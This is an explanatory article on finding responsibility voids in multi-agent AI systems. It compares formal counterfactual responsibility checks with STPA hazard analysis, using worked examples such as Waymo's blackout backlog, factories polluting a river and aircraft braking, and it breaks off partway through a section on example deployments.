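# STPA hazard analysis and formal checks for responsibility voids in multi-agent AI systems

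## What is a responsibility void, and how can one be found before harm occurs?

A responsibility void, sometimes called a responsibility gap, is a harmful outcome for which no single agent is responsible under the chosen definition of responsibility. Philosophers first studied voids in committees and other human institutions, and researchers now look for them in systems of many interacting AI programs. Logicians and safety engineers each have methods for finding such problems in a design before the system is used. Logicians build a small formal model of the system and test whether any possible outcome is a void. Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangerous states that nothing in the system adequately controls.

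On 20 December 2025, a power failure put out traffic signals across San Francisco while Waymo's driverless taxis were on the streets. The taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and occasionally request a confirmation check before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a concentrated spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses in some cases added to congestion on streets that were already jammed. Removing one car's request would hardly have shortened the queue. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes cars freezing mid-ride and videos of several standing in the road with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the outage itself and says its cars contributed while following their protocol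 as written. It says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and that they had caused no such trouble in smaller outages.

Waymo was probably responsible for the backlog, because it wrote the protocol and has since begun to change it. Whether there is a responsibility void therefore depends on who counts as an agent. Counting only the cars leaves a void, because none of them could have prevented the backlog, whereas Waymo could have.

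SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) describes a hypothetical case closer to the office software that many firms now run. A database slows down at night. A performance agent doubles the database's capacity, a cost agent classifies the extra capacity as waste and starts merging database instances, and a routing agent sends more traffic through the same database. Two minutes later the database is down, and no agent's log contains an error.

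In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that such failures cannot be broken down into failures of individual agents, so an investigator may find no single point of failure. They also report that few organisations in their industry consultations up to mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents to one another outside coding tools, so documented voids among deployed AI agents are scarce. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that agents will soon interact more in the real world, which is the main reason to want a test that can find voids before accidents happen.

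### Three senses of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a sea captain who lost his ship and blamed the winter storms. A criminal court found the captain responsible for negligence, and a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property. Hart added that he was morally responsible for many deaths. The encyclopedia article *Responsibility* uses the story to introduce Hart's distinctions, beginning with the duties that come with a position such as captain. Three senses of responsibility matter for AI systems.

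Role responsibility is a duty that someone assigns in advance to a person, an organisation or a component. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) divide these duties into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. They say an AI system can have only tasks, which an engineer typically defines. The database agents carried out their tasks, but nobody had given any of them the task of keeping the three sets of changes compatible.

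An agent has counterfactual responsibility for a harm if it could have taken an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the other agents then did. This does not depend on the agent's duties or intentions.

The remaining sense of responsibility is accountability, which means being liable to legal or moral sanction after the event. People and institutions can be accountable, but Porter and colleagues deny that AI systems can, since these systems are not legal persons and cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Legislation can partly settle who is accountable. Srinivasan (2026) describes California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that such liability rules presuppose one system with one chain of developer, deployer and user. Tech Policy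 Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* makes a similar objection to the European Union's draft guidelines on reporting serious incidents, and cites the German fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination.

The logicians' test checks only whether some agent was able to prevent the harm, so its result may differ from a court's. A court may find a party liable even when no agent had that ability, or find no one liable even when an agent did.

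Many authors use "responsibility gap" for cases where the agent that acted, often an AI system, lacks the moral standing to bear blame, as Naumov and Tao (2025) point out in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. Naumov and Tao instead use the term for cases where the rules for combining several agents' decisions leave none of them responsible, which can happen in a group of competent adults. From here on, "void" has this second meaning.

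### The counterfactual definition

The definition comes from the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act "only if he could have done otherwise", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated in 1969 and then argued against. Recent work in AI uses a strict version of this condition, in which the agent must have had a strategy that guaranteed the harm would be avoided.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, turn this into a formula for agents who each act once, in a fixed order, knowing what the earlier agents did. Number the agents 1 to n in that order and write vᵢ for the action of agent i. Let γ be the constraint that the agents ought to respect, such as "the database stays up". Agent i is counterfactually responsible when the following is true:

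Rᵢ = ¬γ ∧ ∃vᵢ ∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ γ

The first part, ¬γ, means that the agents violated the constraint. The rest means that agent i had an action (∃vᵢ) that would have guaranteed the constraint whatever the later agents did (∀vᵢ₊₁ … ∀vₙ). The actions of earlier agents stay as they were, because agent i could no longer change them. For the last agent, the "for all" part disappears, and the condition requires only that at least one of its actions would have satisfied the constraint.

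A void is then an outcome in which the constraint fails and Rᵢ is false for every agent. If Rᵢ is true for two or more agents, the result is diffusion of responsibility, which is also a problem because each agent can blame the others.

The formula does not measure blame. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) recounts the true story of Naumov's uncle, who braked for a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry too heavy to stop. The uncle could have avoided the collision by driving on, but once he braked, the lorry driver could not have avoided it. The uncle is therefore the only person counterfactually responsible, even though he was trying to obey the law and broke his neck in the collision.

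### Two factories and a river

The standard example, which Jiang and Naumov adapt from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, has two factories beside a river. It takes 15 kg of pollutant to kill the fish. A pair such as (1,0) lists factory A's action and then factory B's, where 1 means the factory dumps its stock of pollutant and 0 means it does not.

Suppose first that factory A holds 20 kg and factory B holds 10 kg, and both dump. A could have saved the fish by refraining, whatever B did, but B could not, so only A is responsible. If each holds 10 kg, the fish die only when both dump. Either factory could have saved them by refraining, so both are responsible, which is called diffusion.

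If each factory has 20 kg, either can kill the fish alone. When the two act at the same moment, neither can guarantee that the fish survive, because the other may still dump. Nobody is therefore counterfactually responsible if the fish die. If B instead acts after seeing what A has done, one of the three fatal cases changes. When A refrains and B dumps, B is counterfactually responsible because it could have kept the fish alive by refraining too.

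| Actions (A, B) | Fish | Responsible if both act at once | Responsible if B sees A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | alive | – | – |
| (0,1) | dead | nobody | B |
| (1,0) | dead | nobody | nobody |
| (1,1) | dead | nobody | nobody |

The void is {(1,0), (0,1), (1,1)} in the first arrangement and {(1,0), (1,1)} in the second. Having the agents act in order shrinks the void because the later agent gets information that enables it to prevent the harm, so it can be responsible if it doesn't.

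In row (1,0), factory A alone poisoned the river, but it is not responsible under the formula. Had A held back, that would not have guaranteed that the deaths were avoided, because B could still have dumped. A did cause the deaths. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result, and A's 20 kg meets that test. There can therefore be a responsibility void even when the harm has identifiable causes.

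Jiang and Naumov address the oddity with second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is counterfactually responsible. Computing it means applying the same formula again, with the void as the outcome to avoid. When B moves second, A is second-order responsible in both (1,0) and (1,1), because if A had refrained, either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for killing them. If the factories act at the same time, neither has even second-order responsibility, because A's restraint may still lead to (0,1), which is also in the void.

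Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the programme chair assigned a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned no one, nobody is responsible for the missing review in the first sense, but the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody is. If the chair falls ill and has no replacement, there is also a second-order void.

Responsibility can also be defined at higher orders. Suppose three factories, each with 20 kg to dump, act in the order A, B, C. If only C causes the fish to die, C is responsible. If A refrains and B dumps, B has second-order responsibility. If A dumps, A has only third-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n agents each act once in a fixed order, every violation has at least one responsible agent at order n or lower, provided that some combination of actions satisfies the constraint. It is less clear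 how useful it is to identify a responsible agent at higher orders, since factory A is responsible only at the third order even though it dumped enough to kill every fish.

The main alternative is to hold groups responsible. If A refrains and both B and C dump, the smallest group that could still have saved the fish is B and C. Jiang and Naumov object that this brings back the diffusion of responsibility, whereas second-order responsibility identifies B. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead gives each agent a share of responsibility, calculated using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result according to what each participant contributed.

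### When no order helps

Changing the order in which agents decide can sometimes remove a void. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles, that is disqualified unless a man and a woman wear the same colour. If all three choose their colours independently and neither man matches Ann, nobody is responsible for the disqualification. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible for a failure. If she chooses first, there is also no void, but either man could have matched her, so responsibility is diffuse.

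Clemency for prisoners on death row is a counterexample. In many US states, the state executes the prisoner unless both the clemency board and the governor support the petition. Suppose the prisoner is innocent and the board, which decides first, turns the petition down. The board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's life, because the governor might have refused anyway. The governor could not overrule the board, so nobody is counterfactually responsible for the death. The result is the same if the governor decides first and refuses, because the board might have refused anyway and cannot overrule the governor.

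This case has the same structure as the two factories with 20 kg each, except that the harm comes from refusing clemency instead of dumping. Either party can cause the harm alone, but preventing it takes both. If the first party supports clemency and the second refuses it, the second is responsible. The other cases remain in the void. Removing them requires changing the parties' powers, for instance by letting the governor grant clemency over the board's objection. The governor would then be responsible for every execution that followed a petition, and the board would become advisory.

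*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) introduced the clemency example, using Montana's procedure and the case of Barry Beach, a prisoner serving a hundred years. It also shows that whether a void exists depends on how responsibility is defined. Besides counterfactual responsibility, Shi considers responsibility for "seeing to it" that something happens. On Shi's definition, an agent has this responsibility if it could guarantee the result from the start, kept that ability throughout, and took the step that closed off the last alternative. A board that denies the petition meets all three conditions for keeping the prisoner in jail. The void therefore disappears when responsibility covers the power to bring about an outcome as well as the power to prevent it.

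### Where the idea came from

The philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees coined the term "responsibility void" in 2011. Their *Voids or Fragmentation* requires that a responsible agent causally contributed to the outcome and had an alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. This condition is weaker than a guarantee. By that standard, the factory that dumps and the board that refuses are both responsible, since each could have avoided contributing. Some voids remain, as when two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, choose between two equally likely places, and miss each other. Neither friend is responsible, because neither had a choice that was less likely to fail.

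Braham and van Hees's main result is a proof that a procedure which never produces voids and never fragments responsibility must be dictatorial, meaning that one agent can force any outcome. They call responsibility fragmented when the people responsible for an outcome are responsible for different features of it. Suppose a hiring committee ties three ways and the chair's vote gives the job to Ben, a social choice theorist. A member who voted for Alice, another social choice theorist, is responsible for the field of the appointment but not for the fact that a man got it. A member who voted for Charlie, an econometrician, is in the opposite position. Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation to eliminate voids.

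The theorem has two acknowledged limits. It treats nearly every set of outcomes as something an agent might have to answer for, including irrelevant ones such as a candidate's baldness. It also shows only that the procedure can play out in some way that leads to a void or to fragmentation, and that way may never occur in practice. Naumov and Tao reach a related conclusion using the strict definition and no condition about fragmentation. If every outcome, yes or no, must have a responsible agent, then every course of events must pass through a point where a single agent can settle the matter either way. A designer concerned with only one harm can sometimes avoid both a void and a dictator, as in the river example with 10 kg at each factory.

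*The Logic of Responsibility Voids* (Duijf, 2022) brings this literature together by modelling several conceptions of moral responsibility and working out the conditions under which each rules out voids. Comparing them is useful because, as the factory and clemency board examples show, a void under one definition need not be a void under another. The strict definition is still particularly useful in safety work. A void under it means that no agent had an action at its turn that would have made the harm impossible, and a designer will want to know this whatever a court or a moral philosopher would conclude.

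### What a void check takes in and returns

A void check needs the agents, the actions open to each, the order in which they act, and a constraint on combinations of actions that defines the forbidden outcome. Jiang and Naumov's formal models contain exactly these elements. The check goes through every combination that violates the constraint and evaluates Rᵢ for each agent. It either reports that no void exists or lists the combinations that make up the void, and it can also report diffusion and second-order responsibility. Two factories give four combinations, which can be checked by hand, but the number doubles with every further agent that has two actions, and the general problem is computationally hard.

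We can apply this to SiliconANGLE's database example by assuming that the performance, cost and routing agents act in that order and that each sees the earlier changes. Each agent either makes a change (1) or holds back (0), which gives eight combinations. The result depends on how many changes it takes to bring the database down, which isn't given in the story.

If the database fails only when all three changes coincide, each agent could have prevented the failure by holding back, so there is no void and responsibility is diffuse among all three. Suppose instead that any two changes are enough. Once the performance and cost agents have both acted, the routing agent can no longer prevent the failure. Neither of the other two could have guaranteed safety by holding back, because the cost and routing agents might both have acted without the performance agent, and the routing agent might have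 made the second change in place of the cost agent. The void is {(1,1,0), (1,1,1)}, and the performance and cost agents are both second-order responsible. If the agents cannot see one another's changes and in effect act at once, all four failing combinations belong to the void.

The agents' logs would be identical in each of these cases. To get the check's result before deployment, an engineer has to find out how many simultaneous changes the database can handle and what each agent can see of the others, then decide whether the list should also include the people who configured the three agents.

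## How does STPA look for hazards that nobody controls?

STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from the dangerous states a system could get into, whereas a void check starts from a finished list of agents and actions. Analysts then work out who or what has to prevent each state, and which commands and information that requires. They find a hazard that nobody controls when a safety constraint has no one to enforce it, or when whoever is responsible lacks the command or information to do so.

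### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues that older methods of hazard analysis suited simple electromechanical machines but miss accidents in which every component does what its designers intended and the combination is dangerous. These methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. For example, moisture corrodes a tank, the metal weakens, the tank bursts and the fragments injure a worker. Engineers estimate how likely each failure is and try to break the chain, perhaps with a stronger tank or a barrier.

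The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives a harmless example from the car ferries of Washington State. A local rental company had installed an anti-theft device in its cars that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The parked cars moved with the ferries, so the devices disabled them. Ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes a reactor explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014. Operators were restarting the reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets and gave off gas. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare, which disposes of exhaust gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose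 faster than the relief devices could release it until the reactor exploded. The protective devices had all worked as designed. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once confirmed this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A system is safe as long as something enforces the constraints on its behaviour, such as a limit on reactor pressure. An accident happens when components interact in a way that violates a constraint and the controls are too weak to prevent it. Leveson uses "control" broadly, to include physical interlocks, maintenance procedures, management, regulation and even self-interest.

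STAMP also covers broken parts, since a failed valve may point to poor maintenance or a missing backup. This reading is so broad that almost any accident involves inadequate control, so the statement that accidents result from inadequate control is close to a definition. Evidence could refute a narrower claim, that many serious accidents involve no component failure or that the failures explain little of what happened. Leveson supports this claim mainly with case studies, which show that such accidents occur but not how common they are. The database failure in SiliconANGLE's story would be another such case.

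In some of Leveson's cases, a necessary control was missing because everyone thought it was someone else's job. The United States lost a Milstar satellite after a typing error on a data tape for the launch vehicle's software. Nobody had tested the software with the actual tape, because each testing group assumed another group was doing it. At an iron and steel plant studied by the accident researcher Jacques Leplat, a signal that showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to fix it. Leveson lists "unassigned responsibility for safety" among the basic ways control can be inadequate, along with bad commands, commands that nobody carries out properly, and poor feedback.

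### What a controller needs

A controller is a person, organisation or program that makes decisions to keep a process within limits. It sends commands to the process through actuators, such as valves, and receives feedback about the results through sensors. It chooses its commands using decision rules and a process model, which is its representation of the state of the process. A person holds this model in mind, while a program stores it in variables.

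Slides from SREcon EMEA (2025), a conference for engineers who keep online services running, show a simple loop of this kind. The controller is an engineer and the process is a live service. The engineer sees error responses, the timeline of the latest release and customer complaints. From these, the engineer forms a view of what is wrong and can order a rollback to the previous version.

Google's engineers, who have adopted STAMP, use four conditions for control as a checklist. They take the conditions from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby, in Leveson's wording:

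- **Goal:** the controller has something to achieve or maintain. In STAMP, this means the safety constraints that it must enforce.
- **Action:** the controller can affect the state of the process.
- **Model:** the controller has, or is, a model of the process.
- **Observation:** the controller can find out what state the process is in.

The engineer with the rollback command meets all four conditions. Without the error reports and complaints, the engineer would still have the goal and the command but no reason to roll back.

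Poor observation often leads to a wrong model. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and took an indicator to mean that it had. The indicator was wired to show only that the valve had received power, and the valve had not moved. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring wrongly believing that the doors to the car deck were shut. The operators and the captain had a goal and a means of action, so an organisation chart would have shown no gap.

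In the 2026 paper, Leveson applies three management terms to the same loop. Responsibility belongs to the controller, authority is the set of commands assigned to it, and accountability depends at least partly on feedback. An analyst can then analyse a manager or a regulator in the same way as a braking computer.

### Losses and hazards

STPA has four steps, which Leveson and Thomas explain using the wheel brakes of an airliner. The first step sets the purpose of the analysis. Stakeholders list the losses they find unacceptable, such as deaths, damage to the aircraft or a failed mission. Analysts then identify the hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions.

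Losses often depend on things outside the designer's control, but a hazard should be something the designer can control. If a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, the number of people harmed depends on the wind and on how close they live. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, so the release is the hazard.

A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to be in. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard, because an aircraft has to fly. "Brake failure" is not a hazard either, because it is a possible cause of one. Naming causes this early would narrow the search and make it easy to overlook cases in which the brakes have no fault but do not engage.

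The relevant hazard in the braking example is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. To refine it, analysts ask what they would have to control to prevent it, and arrive at deceleration, acceleration and steering. Deceleration gives three narrower hazards:

- The aircraft slows too little after landing, when the crew abandons a takeoff, or while taxiing.
- It slows unevenly and swerves towards other objects.
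- It slows during takeoff after passing V1, the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely abandon the takeoff.

Reversing each hazard produces a constraint. The first constraint requires the aircraft to decelerate within a certain number of seconds of landing or of an abandoned takeoff, and at no less than a certain rate. The handbook leaves the numbers to the engineers. The second is that uneven braking must not cause a loss of directional control or take the aircraft off the runway, taxiway or apron. The third forbids deceleration after V1 during takeoff. These constraints play the same part as γ in the formula for counterfactual responsibility, but nobody has the job of meeting them yet.

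### From constraints to controllers

In the second step, analysts assign that job by drawing a control structure, a diagram in which each controller sits above whatever it controls, with commands running down and feedback running up. They begin with a rough version and add detail. An aircraft can slow down with wheel brakes, reverse thrust, or other means, and the handbook follows the wheel brakes. Wheel braking involves the flight crew, a computer called the brake system control unit (BSCU), and the physical brakes.

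Each party then receives responsibilities, each linked to the constraints it serves. The physical brakes slow the wheels when the crew or the BSCU commands it. The BSCU applies the brakes when the crew asks, pulses them if the wheels skid, and engages them automatically after a landing or an abandoned takeoff (Autobrake). The crew decides when the aircraft needs to brake, chooses between automatic, normal and manual braking, sets up the BSCU beforehand, and monitors the braking so it can disable the BSCU and brake manually if something goes wrong.

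These are role responsibilities and do not imply blame. For this reason, Leveson expects that STAMP models will probably be of little use in lawsuits. After two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, investigators identified 130 factors in the accident. The military court-martialled only one officer, who was acquitted.

Assigning a responsibility does not ensure that the controller can fulfil it. Leveson and Thomas therefore work backwards from each responsibility. They ask what commands the controller needs, what it must know in order to choose between them, and what feedback would supply that knowledge. For the BSCU's duty to handle skids, the result looks like this:

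| Constraint | Responsibility | Command | Process model | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven deceleration must not cause loss of directional control or take the aircraft off its path | BSCU pulses the brakes in a skid | Pulse the brakes | The aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds; inertial reference unit, which senses the aircraft's motion |

The same reasoning applies to the crew's duty to step in when the BSCU malfunctions. The crew needs one command to disarm the BSCU and another to apply the brakes directly. It also needs to know when the BSCU is malfunctioning, so the design has to include some report of BSCU faults. Without this report, the crew is still formally responsible for taking over but has no reliable way of knowing when.

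This derivation applies the four conditions for control to one responsibility at a time. The responsibility supplies the goal, and the other columns supply the action, the model and the observation. The derivation also gives each sensor a purpose, which is to provide a signal that some controller needs for a particular decision.

The references from responsibilities back to constraints help analysts find gaps. In the handbook's sample list, the only responsibility that refers to the ban on slowing after V1 belongs to the crew, who decide when to brake. But Autobrake can apply the brakes without a new decision by the crew, so the BSCU can violate a constraint that none of its listed responsibilities refers to. The list is only illustrative, and the third step of the analysis closes this gap, but a reader could have found it earlier by comparing the constraints with the responsibilities.

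### Checking the diagram

Leveson and Thomas say that simply drawing the control structure can make some flaws obvious. They name three:

- A controller can send commands but lacks the feedback to choose safe ones.
- Feedback goes to someone who has no ability to do anything about it.
- Several controllers can send conflicting commands to the same component, and nothing can detect or resolve the conflict.

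The Moerdijk plant had the first flaw. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots that formed, and the operators, who could adjust the heat, had no information on how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting up too slowly, so they increased the heat.

The handbook also recommends a review of the finished diagram, which comes down to four questions:

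1. Does every physical process have at least one controller?
2. Do the responsibilities conflict with one another or leave gaps?
3. Does each controller have the commands it needs to meet its responsibilities?
4. Does each controller have the feedback it needs?

Leveson and Thomas say a process with no controller often indicates an error, though not always. They make the question about feedback optional early in a project, when engineers may not yet know what feedback will be available, and rely on the later steps to find what is missing.

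The second question bears most directly on hazards that nobody controls, but it depends heavily on the earlier work. If the first step misses a hazard, there is no constraint to assign, so reviewers won't see a gap. A reviewer of the Milstar programme, for example, would have found the gap only if somebody had written down that one group must test the software with the actual tape.

The diagram's level of detail also affects which gaps analysts can find. The handbook recommends starting with a single "flight crew" rather than two or three separate pilots, to keep the diagram manageable. At that level, every crew duty has an owner. Analysts can see whether each pilot expects another to perform a duty only when they split the crew into individuals. A single box labelled "agents" in a diagram of an AI system would hide the same problem. Other researchers have since extended STPA to deal more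 fully with several controllers acting together.

An arrow in the diagram means only that the design provides a way to send a command or feedback, not that the sender will use it, the message will arrive, or the recipient will comply. Air traffic controllers have authority over pilots, so the arrow for their instructions runs down to the pilots. But the radio may fail, the controllers may send the wrong instruction or none at all, and to keep the flight safe, the pilots may disregard an instruction. Leveson and Thomas add that designers may not want recipients to follow every command, since disobeying one can prevent a loss in an unforeseen situation.

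Analysts examine the commands and feedback in the diagram one by one. They cannot run the diagram to see which combinations of actions end in a hazard, because it is not an executable model, and it often includes people, for whom no such model exists. The requirements that come out of their examination can later go into a model that a computer can run.

### Commands that lead to hazards

In the third step, analysts look for cases where each command in the diagram would lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types of unsafe control action. The table gives an example of each for Autobrake, with the constraint analysts get by reversing it.

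| Type | Unsafe control action | Resulting constraint on Autobrake |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll when the BSCU is armed | It must brake during the landing roll when the BSCU is armed |
| Given when it should not be | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff | It must not brake during a normal takeoff |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | Autobrake starts braking too late after touchdown | It must start braking within a set time of touchdown |
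| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | It must keep braking until the aircraft reaches taxi speed |

The second row adds the missing responsibility. The crew already had to decide when braking was needed, and now the BSCU must not brake during a normal takeoff.

Each entry must state the circumstances, because whether braking is safe depends on them, and engineers would leave a command out of the design if it were always unsafe. The entry must also describe the aircraft's actual state, not the controller's model of it. For example, "Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff" is correct, but "Autobrake brakes when it wrongly registers a landing" is not, because it includes one explanation of the error and may lead analysts to overlook others.

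When a command has a quantity or direction, analysts also need to check that value, since braking can be too weak, too strong or uneven between the wheels. Leveson and Thomas count these cases under the second type and describe the four types as provably complete. That rules out a fifth type of unsafe command, but analysts can still miss a dangerous situation within one of the four.

STPA treats people the same way as software. The crew can act unsafely by leaving the BSCU on when the brakes are behaving abnormally, or by switching it off when the brakes are working normally and the aircraft needs the anti-skid function. The right choice depends on the state of the brakes, so the crew needs accurate feedback about it.

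Analysts record an unsafe action even if the design already has a safeguard against its consequences. For instance, they list Autobrake failing to brake even though the pilots could brake by hand, because in the worst case the pilots might react too late or the manual system might not work. Otherwise, each controller could depend on another to make up for its unsafe behaviour without anyone checking whether the other can.

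### Explaining how it could happen

In the fourth step, analysts look for loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might act unsafely or why a safe command might have no effect. An unsafe action can come from a physical failure of the controller, a flawed decision rule, a bad command from another controller, or a process model that does not match reality. If the process model is wrong, the analysts then ask what feedback could have produced the error.

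For example, Autobrake might not brake after landing because the BSCU's process model incorrectly shows that the aircraft has stopped. During anti-skid braking, the measured wheel speed can briefly drop to zero while the aircraft is still moving fast, and the BSCU can misinterpret this correct sensor reading as a stop.

Another possible reason is that the BSCU has received no sign of the touchdown, so that its process model still has the aircraft in the air. The handbook lists several ways this could happen:

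- The wheels slide over a wet runway and turn too slowly.
- Filtering delays the wheel-speed signal.
- A landing in a crosswind produces conflicting signals about whether the aircraft is on the ground.
- The wheel-speed sensors fail.
- The switches that detect contact with the ground fail.

Only the last two involve a broken part. An analysis that includes security would add an attacker who blocks or falsifies the signals.

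Much the same thing happened when a Lufthansa Airbus A320 crashed at Warsaw in September 1993. Thomas (2018) explains in slides about the crash that the software checked for a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and for wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft landed in a crosswind with one side touching first, and its wheels slid over the wet runway. The wheel brakes were unavailable for four seconds and the thrust reversers for nine, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died and 56 were injured. The software had operated as designed, and Airbus later lowered the load threshold to two tons. The case confirms that the handbook's scenario is realistic and that a search for failed components would have missed it. However, the handbook appeared 25 years after the crash, so its list is not evidence that STPA would have predicted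 the accident.

The other group of scenarios begins with a correct command. The BSCU may send the order to brake, but a wiring error could keep it from reaching the brakes, or low hydraulic pressure could make it ineffective. The brakes may also engage properly while the aircraft keeps sliding on a wet runway. No controller has given an unsafe command in any of these cases, so an analysis that stopped after the third step would not find them.

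Google's engineers sort scenarios into four kinds, according to whether the fault lies in the controller's behaviour, the feedback it receives, the delivery of its command, or the response of the process. Slides from the STAMP Workshop (2026) also present four classes of scenario, credited to Thomas. Analysts can use these categories to look for faults at every point around the control loop.

Leveson and Thomas warn against reducing this step to a list of single causes such as "sensor failure" or "loss of power", because such a list hides how several conditions combine. In one of their scenarios, the BSCU correctly orders the brakes to engage after landing, but nothing happens because an earlier command had switched the braking system to an alternate mode that bypasses the BSCU. That earlier command may also have been reasonable when the controller gave it. To prevent the hazard, a controller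 would have to know which mode the system was in and have the duty to act on it. Analysts can now check whether the design includes such a controller.

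## Do STPA and void checks find the same gaps?

STPA and void checks find some of the same gaps. STPA analysts can find that nobody has the duty to prevent a harm that several agents could have prevented, while a void check can show that a harm was unpreventable by anyone even though every duty has an owner. The three made-up deployments below are small enough to work through by hand. In each one, the agents act in a fixed order, and every agent has two actions, written 1 and 0.

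### A shared spending cap

Suppose a company lets two AI agents place orders with suppliers. Agent A buys computing time and agent B buys equipment. Together they may spend up to $10,000 a day, but each may place a single order of up to $12,000, because nobody changed the individual limits when the company lowered the cap. Each agent is considering a $12,000 order and chooses either 1, to place it, or 0, to hold back. Agent A chooses first, and agent B sees A's choice before making its own.

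The agents keep within the cap only if neither places its order, so the constraint is γ = ¬(a ∨ b). The formula for counterfactual responsibility then gives:

R_A = (a ∨ b) ∧ ∃a ∀b ¬(a ∨ b)

R_B = (a ∨ b) ∧ ∃b ¬(a ∨ b)

R_A is always false, because B might order even if A holds back. R_B is true only when A has held back and B has ordered.

| Actions (A, B) | Total spending | Counterfactually responsible | Second-order responsible |
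|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | $0 | – | – |
| (0,1) | $12,000 | B | – |
| (1,0) | $12,000 | nobody | A |
| (1,1) | $24,000 | nobody | A |

The void is {(1,0), (1,1)}, as it was for the two factories with 20 kg of pollutant each.

An STPA analyst would start with the hazard that the day's orders exceed the cap, then reverse it to get the constraint that the orders must not exceed the cap. The control structure has a procurement manager above the two agents and the agents above the ordering system.

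| Controller | Responsibility | Command | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement manager | Set each agent's order limit | Change a limit | Monthly spending report |
| Agent A | Buy computing time within its own limit | Place an order | Prices, demand for computing |
| Agent B | Buy equipment within its own limit | Place an order | Prices, stock levels, A's orders |

Nobody in the table is responsible for the day's total. An analyst who compares the constraint with the responsibilities will see this, so both methods flag the design.

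The two methods point to different remedies, however. Agent A is second-order responsible only because it moves first; if B moved first, B would be instead. The control structure gives no reason to single out either agent, but it suggests that somebody needs to control the total.

Suppose the manager gives that duty to agent B. The list of responsibilities is now complete, but B still cannot cancel A's order, so the void remains. The analyst should notice this at the next review question, which is whether each controller has the commands it needs. A better repair is a budget program that acts last and can refuse the day's orders. The program then owns the total and has a suitable command, and the void disappears because the program could have prevented any overspending. If A places no order, B orders and the program allows the order, then B and the program are both responsible.

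Whether the methods agree also depends on the size of the orders. If each order costs $8,000, the agents exceed the cap only when both buy. Either agent could have prevented that by not buying, so there is no void and responsibility is diffuse. The control structure is unchanged and still gives nobody responsibility for the total.

Duties without an owner also turn up in plans for real AI systems. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used published safety frameworks and regulations to reconstruct how a generic AI developer might control the coding agents it uses internally. They examined the result with three methods, including STPA and STECA, a related method for early-stage plans. Using STECA, they found four control actions with no named party to carry them out, including incident reporting and the authority to pause,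 restrict or reroute the AI system. They do not conclude that these duties lack owners in practice, since companies may have owners they have not disclosed.

### Two votes to halt

In the second deployment, an automated clean-up job has started deleting customer records that the company must keep. Halting it takes two votes, first from a monitoring agent (m) and then from a human operator (o), where 1 means voting to halt and 0 means abstaining. The constraint is that the job stops, so γ = m ∧ o.

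| Actions (monitor, operator) | Job | Counterfactually responsible | Second-order responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | halted | – | – |
| (1,0) | continues | operator | – |
| (0,1) | continues | nobody | monitor |
| (0,0) | continues | nobody | monitor |

The void is {(0,0), (0,1)}. As with the clemency board and the governor, the first party cannot guarantee the result and the second cannot overrule a refusal.

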